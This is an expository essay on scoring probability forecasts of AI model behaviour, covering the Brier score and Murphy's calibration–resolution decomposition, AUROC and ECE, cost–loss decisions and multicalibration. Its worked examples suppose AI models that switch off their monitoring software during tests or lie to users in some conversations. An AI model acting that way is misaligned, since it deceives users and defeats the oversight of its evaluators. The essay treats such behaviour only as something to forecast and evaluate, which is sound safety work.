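# Calibration and resolution in forecasts of how AI systems behave

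## How a probability forecast is scored and what the score is made of

Calibration and resolution are two properties of probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability they use, events given that probability happen that often, so events given 30% happen in 30% of cases. A forecaster has resolution if the event is more common among cases given one probability than among cases given another. A forecaster can have one property without the other. For example, someone who knows only how often a model misbehaves overall can be calibrated by forecasting that rate in every case, but their forecasts will have no resolution. Meteorologists worked out most of the theory between 1950 and 1973. Psychologists later applied it to human judgment and to geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to AI systems.

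A forecast of AI behaviour may give the probability that a coming model will do a particular thing, such as switching off the software that monitors it during a test. It may instead predict a rate, such as the share of test conversations in which the model will lie to its user, or give the probability that the model will solve a particular task, such as a programming problem. Scoring treats each of these as a list of cases, each with a probability and an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A predicted rate of 20% becomes a probability of 20% for every conversation. A single question about a coming model gives only one case, which is too few to measure calibration. That requires many such questions, about many behaviours or many models.

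### The Brier score

The usual score for such a list is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. It comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for grading rain forecasts. With N cases, and writing pᵢ for the forecast in case i and yᵢ for the outcome,

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

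Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier added the errors on "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and makes the worst score 2. The original paper's score of 0.19 for ten actual forecasts would therefore be 0.095 on the current scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on that scale.

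Why square the difference? Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, announcing whatever number scores well and keeping their real opinion to themselves. Squaring removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q and announces p. The score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other part is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by announcing the probability they believe. A score with this property is called proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, is not a proper score. Somebody who believes that a model will misbehave 20% of the time expects an average distance of 0.32 from saying 20% but only 0.20 from saying 0%. A developer that paid its forecasters by that rule would get forecasts of 0% whenever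 they thought misbehaviour less likely than not.

### Three forecasters and one model

Suppose that evaluators put a model through 100 test scenarios and that it misbehaves in 20 of them. Three forecasters gave their probabilities beforehand.

Forecaster A said 20% every time. The squared error is 0.64 on the 20 scenarios with misbehaviour and 0.04 on the other 80, which averages to 0.16.

Forecaster B judged 25 scenarios dangerous and gave the model a 60% chance of misbehaving in each. For each of the remaining 75, B put the chance at 6.7% (one in fifteen). The model misbehaved in 15 of the 25 and in 5 of the 75, so B's Brier score is 0.107.

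Forecaster C picked out the same 25 scenarios as B but said 90% for them and 30% for the rest. C scores 0.17.

A's forecast matches the overall frequency exactly but doesn't help anyone decide which scenarios to watch. C identified the quarter of the scenarios that contains three quarters of the misbehaviour, but has the worst score of the three because C's forecasts are far too high. They average 45% over all 100 scenarios, while the true rate is 20%. A and C have similar scores, 0.16 and 0.17, so the scores alone don't show how different the two forecasters are.

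### Taking the score apart

Sanders (1963), who studied forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described forecasting as sorting cases into categories of likelihood and then labelling each category with a probability. Sanders showed that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of the sorting and a measure of the labelling. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score further, into three parts. Most people now use Murphy's version, which can be derived with only school algebra.

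If the forecaster uses K different probabilities, pₖ is the kth probability, nₖ is the number of cases that received it, and oₖ is the fraction of those cases in which the event happened. The base rate, o, is the fraction of all N cases in which the event happened.

Start with a single group. A fraction oₖ of its cases cost (1 − pₖ)² each, and the remaining 1 − oₖ cost pₖ² each, so the average squared error in the group is

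oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2pₖoₖ + oₖ

Adding and subtracting oₖ² turns the right-hand side into

(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

This is the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with an observed frequency in the place of a belief. Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share nₖ/N of the cases. The result is Sanders's two-part form:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N)oₖ(1 − oₖ) = miscalibration + refinement

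The miscalibration term is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency in each group. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The refinement score is the variance of the outcomes within the groups. Although pₖ does not appear in it, the forecaster still influences it by choosing which cases to group together, as Yates (1982) points out in *External Correspondence*. The score falls to zero if the forecaster never gives the same probability to a case where the event happens and a case where it does not.

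Murphy's step was to split the refinement score. The weighted average of the group frequencies oₖ is the base rate o, so their weighted variance is

Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² = Σₖ (nₖ/N)oₖ² − o²

The refinement score equals o − Σₖ (nₖ/N)oₖ². Replacing the sum with the help of the line above gives

refinement = o(1 − o) − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² = uncertainty − resolution

Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, gets there in one line from the law of total variance, by which the variance of the outcomes is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. Putting the pieces together,

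Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

The uncertainty term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three forecasters. B's resolution is 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.20)² + 0.75 × (0.067 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.053, and C's is the same because C sorted the scenarios the same way. C's miscalibration is 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.60)² + 0.75 × (0.30 − 0.067)² ≈ 0.063.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
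|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.107 |
| C | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

So C gains 0.053 on A by sorting, loses 0.063 by labelling, and finishes 0.01 behind. A is perfectly calibrated and uninformative.

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each term is either a Brier score or the difference between two. The miscalibration term is the improvement in the score when each forecast value is replaced with the frequency observed when the forecaster used it. The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who gives the base rate every time, and the resolution term is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat that score. In the example, B is C after recalibration and A is the constant forecaster, so C's score can be decomposed from the three totals alone, which are 0.17 for C, 0.107 for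 B and 0.16 for A.

### What each term depends on

The uncertainty term depends on how often the event happens, not on the forecasts. It peaks at 0.25, when the event happens half the time, and shrinks as the event becomes rare. If a model misbehaves in 1 scenario out of 100, a forecaster who always says 1% has a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent but reflects no ability to tell one scenario from another. In a medical example from Yates, two diagnosticians score 0.13 and 0.23. The disease was present in 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second one's, so their uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.2475. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than the base rate would have done and the second did better, even though the first had the better score. Comparing a score with that of a simple baseline, such as the base rate, measures skill.

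A still deserves some credit, because choosing 20% took some knowledge of the base rate. Yates shows that a forecaster who always says the same number c scores o(1 − o) + (c − o)², so the best constant is the base rate, o. Not every forecaster knows that rate. A banker has a fair idea how often personal loans default, but most other people do not. Saying 50% on all 100 scenarios would have scored 0.25.

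Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to forecast verification, note that a statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but can never improve resolution. Anyone who has C's forecasts and a record of what happened can turn them into B's, at least for new scenarios that resemble the recorded ones, but no correction can turn A's forecasts into B's. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, express the same fact through the refinement score, which is the lowest Brier score anyone could reach while keeping the forecaster's groups. The refinement score is 0.107 for C and 0.16 for A, whose Brier score is already 0.16.

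*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports such a gain in people, with figures for both of Murphy's terms. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous, where half of the cells were. Among the participants who had practised alongside an image classifier with cautious probabilities, the miscalibration term fell from about 0.06 to about 0.04. Their resolution rose from 0.058 by only 0.010, and that rise was not credibly larger than in the groups that saw more confident probabilities or none. They had moved some of the way from C towards B. Their numbers became less extreme, but there is little sign that they improved more than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

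Foster and Hart also prove the two-part identity for groups finer than the ones the forecaster's own numbers create. Calibration always depends on how the forecasts are grouped. A is calibrated over all 100 scenarios together, but not within the 25 that B flagged or within the other 75. A forecast 20% in both groups, while the frequencies were 60% and 6.7%, so the miscalibration term measured with this grouping is 0.053.

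If evaluators fix the categories of scenario in advance and ask for a misbehaviour rate in each, every forecaster has the same grouping and therefore the same refinement score. Their scores then differ only in the squared gap between predicted and observed rates. Knowing which categories have high misbehaviour rates reduces this gap, whereas in B's score the same knowledge would appear as resolution.

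Few real forecasters keep to two values. If every forecast is a different number, each group holds a single case, every oₖ is 0 or 1, and the resolution is perfect regardless of the forecaster's skill. Analysts therefore put similar forecasts into bins and treat each bin as a group. This makes the identity slightly inexact, because it then describes the rounded forecasts rather than the ones the forecaster issued. Siegert worked through 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the last. With five bins, the miscalibration term was 0.0225, the resolution 0.125 and the uncertainty 0.241, which combined to within 0.0001 of the true Brier score of 0.139. Recalibrating the same forecasts by fitting a smooth curve instead of counting within bins changed the terms by far more than that error, lowering miscalibration to 0.010 and resolution to 0.113. With so few cases,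 the terms are rough estimates under either method.

### Sharpness, discrimination and the common measures

Sharpness is the spread of the forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define it as a property of the forecasts only, whereas calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events. Resolution is also a joint property, so it differs from sharpness, although the two are easy to confuse. Measured as the variance of the forecasts, sharpness is 0 for A, 0.053 for B and 0.068 for C. B's sharpness equals its resolution, as it must for any calibrated forecaster, because the forecasts equal the group frequencies. A forecaster who chose 25 scenarios at random and said 90% for those and 30% for the other 75 would be exactly as sharp as C. In a typical draw, the model would misbehave in 5 of the 25 and 15 of the 75,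 which is 20% of each group, so the resolution would be zero. The Brier score would be 0.29.

Discrimination is the ability to separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. It usually goes along with resolution, but resolution does not depend on which group gets the higher probabilities. If B's labels were swapped, with 6.7% given to the 25 dangerous scenarios and 60% to the others, the resolution would still be 0.053, but the Brier score would rise to 0.39. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is certain and wrong every time, which has the highest resolution possible and a miscalibration term of 1. Yates describes an analyst who gives probabilities of 0, 20%, 40% and so on to all the days on which the Dow Jones average will rise, and odd multiples of 10% to all the others. These forecasts separate the two kinds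 of day perfectly, but nobody could use them without knowing the code.

The most common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares it to how often one would win a bet on the higher number. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of such cases. For A, all of them are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value for a coin flip. For B, 1,050 pairs are in the right order, 500 are ties and 50 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 1,300/1,600, or 0.81. B with the labels exchanged would get 0.19, so this measure does register direction.

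C also gets an AUROC of 0.81, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and C puts the scenarios in the same order as B. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. A report that gave only AUROCs would therefore rate B and C as equals, but a reader who took C's 30% at face value would expect misbehaviour in 22 or 23 of the 75 quieter scenarios, when it occurred in only 5.

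To measure calibration alone, machine-learning papers mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency across bins. It differs from the miscalibration term mainly in that the gaps are not squared. C's ECE is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.233 = 0.25, while A and B both have an ECE of 0. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes A's combination of an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5 as a degenerate case and recommends looking at both numbers.

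A thought experiment in *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), a paper on predicting whether a language model's answers are correct, shows how badly ECE can mislead on its own. The model is right half the time. An oracle says 100% for each right answer and 0% for each wrong one, while a base-rate forecaster always says 50%. Both have an ECE of 0. A third forecaster says 75% for every right answer and 25% for every wrong one. This separates right from wrong perfectly, yet its ECE is worse than that of a fourth forecaster who picks numbers between 25% and 75% at random. The Brier score ranks the four sensibly: 0 for the oracle, 0.0625 for the third forecaster, 0.25 for the base rate and about 0.27 for the random numbers.

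### A warning about names

Murphy called the miscalibration term "reliability", and much of the literature still does. The name is misleading because a larger value means less reliable forecasts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which decomposes a language model's forecasts on prediction markets, reports "reliability" and notes that lower is better. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest "miscalibration" instead. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses that name and calls Murphy's resolution "discrimination".

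The terminology also varies between papers. Sanders used "resolution" for the refinement score, where lower is better, so Yates distinguishes "Sanders resolution" from "Murphy resolution". Vieira calls the refinement score "sharpness" and uses "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts. With an unfamiliar paper, it is safest to go by the formula.

### Other proper scores

Squared error is not the only score that can be split this way. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score (one on which a forecaster does best only by forecasting honestly) splits into uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration, for events with any finite number of possible outcomes. Bröcker credits the yes-or-no case to the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. The best-known alternative to Brier's score is the logarithmic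 score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who is certain and wrong therefore gets an infinitely bad score. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.500, B 0.352 and C 0.556. The uncertainty is 0.500, the same as A's score. B and C each have a resolution of 0.148, and C has a miscalibration of 0.204. The three rank in the same order as under Brier's score, but C is further behind.

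Different proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, which is also proper. Forecasts whose Brier miscalibration shrinks to zero are calibrated under every bounded proper score, but the amount of credit for sorting depends on the score.

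Bröcker does find one ordering that holds under every strictly proper score. If one forecaster's numbers contain everything needed to imitate another's, the first forecaster has at least as much resolution. C therefore has at least as much resolution as A, since anyone can ignore C's numbers and say 20%. But the guarantee covers only resolution. Bröcker notes that when the stated probabilities are miscalibrated, we can't say in general which of two forecasters will have the better total score, even if one knows everything the other does. A small change in C's forecasts would have reversed A's lead. If C had said 85% and 25% instead of 90% and 30%, C would have scored just under 0.15 and beaten A.

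## The case for requiring calibration first

The main reason for requiring calibration first is that most people who receive a probability forecast can't check it, so they act on the number they are given. If the number is wrong, they may do the wrong thing even when the forecaster has ranked the cases perfectly. On this view, nobody should base decisions on a forecaster's numbers until those numbers have proved to be calibrated. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls a forecaster trustworthy if people can confidently treat the predictions as if they were the truth.

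### What a wrong number costs

Meteorologists have long used a simple model of such decisions. A precaution has a fixed cost, whether or not the event happens. Without the precaution, the event causes a loss. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the best policy by comparing the two averages. If the event has probability p, going without the precaution costs p × loss on average, so the rule is:

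take the precaution when p > cost / loss

Suppose the precaution is to have a person supervise a test scenario, at a cost of 1, and unsupervised misbehaviour causes a loss of 4. The threshold is then 25%. The three forecasters in the earlier example faced 100 scenarios, and the model misbehaved in 20 of them.

A gave every scenario a 20% chance of misbehaviour, which is below the 25% threshold, so A's user never supervises and has a total loss of 80 from the 20 cases of misbehaviour. B's user supervises only the 25 scenarios that B put at 60%, not the 75 that B put at 6.7%. The loss is 25 from supervision and 20 from the five cases of misbehaviour among the 75, or 45 in total. C put the same 25 scenarios at 90% and the rest at 30%, all above the threshold, so C's user supervises everything and has a loss of 100.

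C sorted the scenarios exactly as B did, yet C's user pays the most and would have saved 20 by using the base rate instead. Richardson measures this with relative value, which is the saving over the base rate divided by the saving that perfect forecasts would bring. Perfect forecasts would cost 20 here, a saving of 60, so the relative value is 35/60 = 0.58 for B, 0 for A and −20/60 = −0.33 for C. The European weather centre ECMWF advises users to use the base rate when this value is negative.

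Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) show in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that miscalibration does harm only where the forecast and the observed frequency fall on opposite sides of the threshold. There, the extra cost per case is the loss multiplied by the distance between the observed frequency and the threshold. C's 90% forecasts did no harm, because the true frequency of 60% also justified supervision. C's 30% forecasts added 4 × (0.25 − 0.067), or about 0.73, per scenario. Over 75 scenarios that comes to 55, the whole difference between B and C.

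C's forecasts are therefore harmless to some users. If the loss stays at 4 and supervision becomes more expensive, the totals change as follows.

| Cost of supervision | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80 | 45 | 100 |
| 2 | 50% | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 75% | 80 | 80 | 95 |

At a cost of 2, C's user makes the same choices as B's. At a cost of 3, C's user is again the worst off, this time because of the 90% forecast. Whatever the cost, A's and B's users never do worse than they would by relying on the base rate.

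That holds for calibrated forecasters in general. Rivkin and colleagues state it in terms of swap regret, the amount a user could have saved by replacing one action with another every time they took it. The user of C whose cost is 1 has a swap regret of 20, because they supervised 100 times when never supervising would have cost less. The users of A and B have none. Rivkin and colleagues credit Foster and Vohra with showing in 1998 that a forecaster with low calibration error guarantees low swap regret for everyone who acts on the forecasts. This guarantee matters to anyone who publishes forecasts about an AI system, because they rarely know their readers' costs and losses.

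*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) raises the question of whether such a guarantee requires full calibration, and the later work of Rivkin and colleagues relies on a weaker condition. Forecasts need to be right only on average within each set that would lead a user to the same action. For a user with a threshold of 25%, there are two such sets, the forecasts above 25% and those below. A forecaster who doesn't know the users has to meet this condition for every threshold they might have, which leaves much less room for error.

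### When the order is not enough

Medicine has the best-documented cases of this problem. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that British doctors can use to predict a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. In a validation study with two million patients, QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776, so NICE Framingham was very slightly better at distinguishing patients who would fall ill from those who wouldn't. But it overestimated the risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore nearly double the number of men selected for treatment.

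Errors in the other direction lead to undertreatment. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for an infection that affects dialysis patients, gives an example of each. If a model puts the risk that treatment will fail at 60% when it is really 30%, doctors may remove a catheter unnecessarily, and the patient may permanently lose the form of dialysis that depends on it. If the model puts the risk at 20% when it is really 50%, they may intervene too late. Van Calster and colleagues add that a wrong estimate can hurt people before anyone bases a decision on it, as when a model overstates a couple's chance of having a child through IVF. Yet studies of machine-learning models in medicine leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery.

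Deciding whether to release an AI model has the same form if the developer has set an absolute limit. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it lies to users in fewer than 1% of conversations. Three candidate versions have true rates of 2%, 3% and 5%, and a forecaster estimates 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%. The forecasts rank the versions correctly, so the developer could safely use them to pick the most honest of the three. But they wrongly put all three under the 1% limit.

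Low thresholds make this worse. When the possible loss is large compared with the cost of the precaution, the rule is to act even at small probabilities. Richardson lists estimates of this cost-to-loss ratio from several trades: 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The ratio could be even lower for delaying a model that might do serious damage. Suppose the ratio is 0.01 and a forecaster says 0.5% when the true frequency is 3%. This error adds only 0.000625 to the miscalibration term, but people who rely on the forecast will skip the precaution and lose, on average, three times what it would have cost. A good average calibration figure is therefore weak reassurance about a release decision, which depends on whether the forecasts are right near the threshold.

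The argument doesn't apply to every decision. If evaluators have enough staff to supervise only 25 scenarios, they will choose the same 25 whether they use B's forecasts or C's, so C's inflated numbers do no harm.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

People who put calibration first usually want forecasts to be more than calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues' rule for choosing between forecasters is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. C has the sharpest forecasts of the three but is not calibrated. A and B are both calibrated, and B is sharper, so the rule selects B.

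For forecasts of a quantity, such as wind speed, a sharper forecast gives a narrower range. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour forecasts for a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. For all three methods, the ranges meant to contain the actual speed 90% of the time did so in 88% to 90% of cases, so this check hardly distinguished them. But the ranges had an average width of 7.5 metres per second for the method that extended the latest reading, 6.6 for a standard statistical model, and 5.3 for a model that also used readings from nearby weather towers. Earlier comparisons of this kind had mostly looked at calibration, and Gneiting and colleagues close with a single recommendation, which is to assess sharpness too.

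They only conjectured that following the rule leads to ideal forecasts. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, complained that their definition of calibration was not general enough. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) reports that Tsyplakov then proved the principle for a suitable definition, but doubted that it was of much practical use because forecasters are hardly ever perfectly calibrated.

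Pohle's own version replaces sharpness with resolution and drops the condition that calibration come first. Accurate forecasting then means keeping miscalibration low and resolution high, and a forecaster may give up some calibration for more resolution, or the reverse. One of Pohle's examples shows why dropping the condition might be right. The quantity to forecast is the sum of two independent random parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows neither part and always forecasts 0, which is perfectly calibrated and has a mean squared error of 2. Another has a noisy reading of the first part and reports it unadjusted. If the noise has a variance of ½, this forecaster's mean squared error is 1.5, although the forecasts are too extreme and have a miscalibration of 0.17. A strict calibration requirement would exclude the second forecaster and keep the first, who is less accurate.

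I think the best answer to this is that the requirement need not exclude anyone for good.

Recalibration would multiply each reading by two thirds and reduce the second forecaster's error to 1.33. Similarly, Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no decisions, no policy that uses only the forecast has a lower expected cost than recalibrating it and then applying the cost-loss threshold. Moving the threshold can work equally well. For example, C's user would have done as well as B's by supervising only when the forecast was above 50%. Both remedies require a record of how C's past forecasts turned out.

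Pohle gives another example that favours calibration. A forecaster who knows the first part exactly but reports it with the sign reversed keeps full resolution, like B with the labels swapped. The reversed forecasts have a mean squared error of 5, compared with 1 for the correct report. Always saying 0, which requires no knowledge, has an error of 2, so it would serve anyone who takes forecasts at face value better than the reversed forecasts would.

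### What a coherent forecaster expects

Another argument comes from the theory of rational belief. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can sell them a set of bets that they think is fair but that is certain to lose them money overall. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns from each outcome must expect to be calibrated.

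In Dawid's set-up, the forecaster gives a probability each day for an event on the next day, such as rain, and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. Someone selects a test set of days, deciding whether to include each day before its outcome is available. The theorem compares the average forecast on those days with the fraction of them on which it rained. The forecaster must give probability 1 to the difference shrinking to zero as the test set grows. This is because the forecaster expects each error (the outcome minus the forecast) to average zero given everything known beforehand, so the errors add up like winnings in a fair game and their average tends to zero. Selecting the days with forecasts close to 30% gives ordinary calibration, but the test set could also be the days that follow a rainy day.

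Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, conclude that coherent forecasters always expect to be calibrated if they know all the earlier outcomes, but only under certain conditions if they don't. A developer's staff who forecast twenty behaviours of a new model before seeing any results don't have this feedback, so those conditions apply to them.

Dawid found the theorem troubling and did not present it as a reason to put calibration first. It troubled him because real forecasters are seldom well calibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must rule out being miscalibrated, whatever the evidence. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical system for medical diagnosis, and revise or replace those probabilities if they prove miscalibrated, even though doing so is incoherent.

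The theorem also doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust the forecaster. Coherent Bayesians expect to be calibrated, but that expectation depends on their own beliefs, which may be badly wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane described somebody who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent but will probably be wrong within days. Oakes (1985) showed that for any such forecaster there is a possible pattern of weather that leaves them miscalibrated, in which whenever they announce one probability, the real chance of rain is another. Forecasters who choose their numbers partly at random can escape this, and can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. *The calibration question* (1984) even proposes a definition under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated, so calibration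 in that sense can't help anyone tell good forecasters from bad ones.

This objection shows that coherence is not a reason to trust a forecaster, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking forecasts against outcomes. Dawid's theorem makes a bad result harder to explain away, because a coherent forecaster who gets feedback is certain of being calibrated in the long run. A long run of miscalibrated forecasts therefore counts against the beliefs that produced them. Low resolution doesn't count against a forecaster's beliefs in this way, since A's constant 20% may be the honest forecast of someone who can't tell the scenarios apart.

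### Calibration within subgroups

A more practical objection is that forecasts can be calibrated overall and still be wrong within subgroups, as A's were. Suppose a model faces 100 coding tasks and 100 conversations, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of misbehaviour in each. The model misbehaves in 50 of the coding tasks and 10 of the conversations. That is 30% of the 200 cases, so the forecaster is calibrated overall, but the forecasts are 20 percentage points too low for coding and 20 too high for conversation. With the original cost of 1 and loss of 4, a user who believes the forecasts supervises everything, for a total of 200. Forecasts of 50% for coding and 10% for conversation would have reduced the total to 140, with 100 from supervising the coding tasks and 40 from misbehaviour in the conversations.

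Neither recalibration nor a different threshold can recover the 60, because the forecaster gave the same number to both kinds of case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term "grouping loss" for the spread of true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. As with miscalibration, how much harm it does depends on the threshold. If supervision took so little effort that even a 10% risk justified it, the user would be right to supervise every case, and giving both kinds the same forecast would do no harm.

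The usual reply is to require calibration within subgroups as well as overall. Multicalibration, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues trace to work by Hébert-Johnson and others in 2018, requires it within every group in a chosen set, and the groups may overlap. Among coding tasks given a 30% chance of misbehavior, the model should misbehave in 30%, and the same should hold for other groups, such as conversations, long tasks and tasks with internet access. In experiments with language models, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that correcting forecasts in this way led to better decisions than ordinary recalibration and took fewer resources than training the model further. Some hospitals have begun to look for calibration errors within subgroups in models already in use. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, for example, examines whether a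 model's calibration has changed for different groups of patients since the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York introduced it.

Coherent forecasters have little reason to object to the stricter test of calibration on subsets of tasks. Dawid's theorem implies that they should expect to be calibrated on any subset that someone picks in advance using information the forecaster has. For example, if they can see which tasks involve coding, they should expect to be calibrated on those tasks.

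But the reply changes what the calibration requirement involves. To pass the test on both coding tasks and conversations, the forecaster has to learn that the model behaves differently in the two, which is the kind of knowledge that gave B resolution. With more and finer groups, the requirement approaches what Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration, where the forecast is right for every possible combination of a patient's characteristics. They consider that utopian and advise against aiming for it. Anyone who requires calibration within subgroups therefore has to decide which groups matter, and each added group requires the forecaster to know more about what makes the model misbehave.

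## The case for requiring resolution first

The opposite view emphasizes the forecaster's knowledge of what makes a model misbehave. Foster and Hart (2023) argue in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the events, but can't sort them well without knowing something about them. On this view, evaluators who want to know whether a forecaster understands a model should look at how the forecaster sorts cases. Wrong probabilities matter less, because a record of outcomes is enough to correct them.

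In Foster and Hart's main example, it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster has noticed the pattern and says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, so they get the same calibration score, although their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. They treat the refinement part of that score as the measure of expertise, and for a given set of cases it falls as resolution rises.

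### Calibration without knowledge

To be calibrated, a forecaster who always says 50% must at least know that it rains half the time. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather, and show that the forecaster can achieve calibration whatever the opponent chooses, but only by making some forecasts at random.

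A forecaster who uses a fixed rule to turn the history so far into today's forecast can't stay calibrated against an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather. The opponent can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the errors for any given forecast probability are always in the same direction, so they never cancel out. Dawid and Oakes both published versions of this argument in 1985.

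A forecaster could give a 50% chance of rain on the first day and, on each later day, forecast the share of earlier days on which it rained. Suppose the first day is dry, so the second forecast is 0%, and it rains. The third forecast is 50%, and the day is dry. The fourth is 33%, and it rains. From then on, the forecast is 50% on odd days, which are dry, and slightly below 50% on even days, which are wet.

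This record looks badly calibrated only if we count 49.5% separately from 50%. If we put the forecasts in a single bin, they average about 50%, and it rains on half the days. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, prove that a fixed rule can always achieve this smoothed calibration, in which nearby forecasts count together, so the impossibility applies only to the strict definition.

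A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts at random, provided that the opponent has to settle the weather before seeing which number the forecaster has drawn. Foster and Hart give a simpler procedure than Foster and Vohra's. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a running total for each one, which is the number of rainy days among the days given that forecast minus the number there should have been. If it rained on 8 of the 20 days given 30%, the total for 30% is 8 − 6 = 2. If it rained on 9 of the 25 days given 40%, the total for 40% is 9 − 10 = −1.

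If a number has a total of zero, the forecaster announces it. If none does, the total for 0% must be positive and the total for 100% must be negative, so the total must change from positive to negative between some pair of neighbouring numbers. The forecaster announces one of these two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their totals. With the totals above, the forecaster announces 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3.

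The forecasts are calibrated if the squares of these totals grow slowly enough. Suppose the forecaster announces c, the total for c is G, and the outcome is y, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The square of the total then changes by 2G(y − c) + (y − c)². The second part is never more than 1, so over a long run only the first part can do serious damage. Leaving out the factor of 2, its expected value is

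⅓ × 2 × (y − 0.3) + ⅔ × (−1) × (y − 0.4) = ⅔ × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

The outcome y has cancelled out, so the opponent's choice of weather doesn't affect this part. A finer grid makes the remainder smaller. In a slight variant of the procedure, the average gap between forecast and frequency falls in the long run to at most half the grid spacing, which would be 5 percentage points here.

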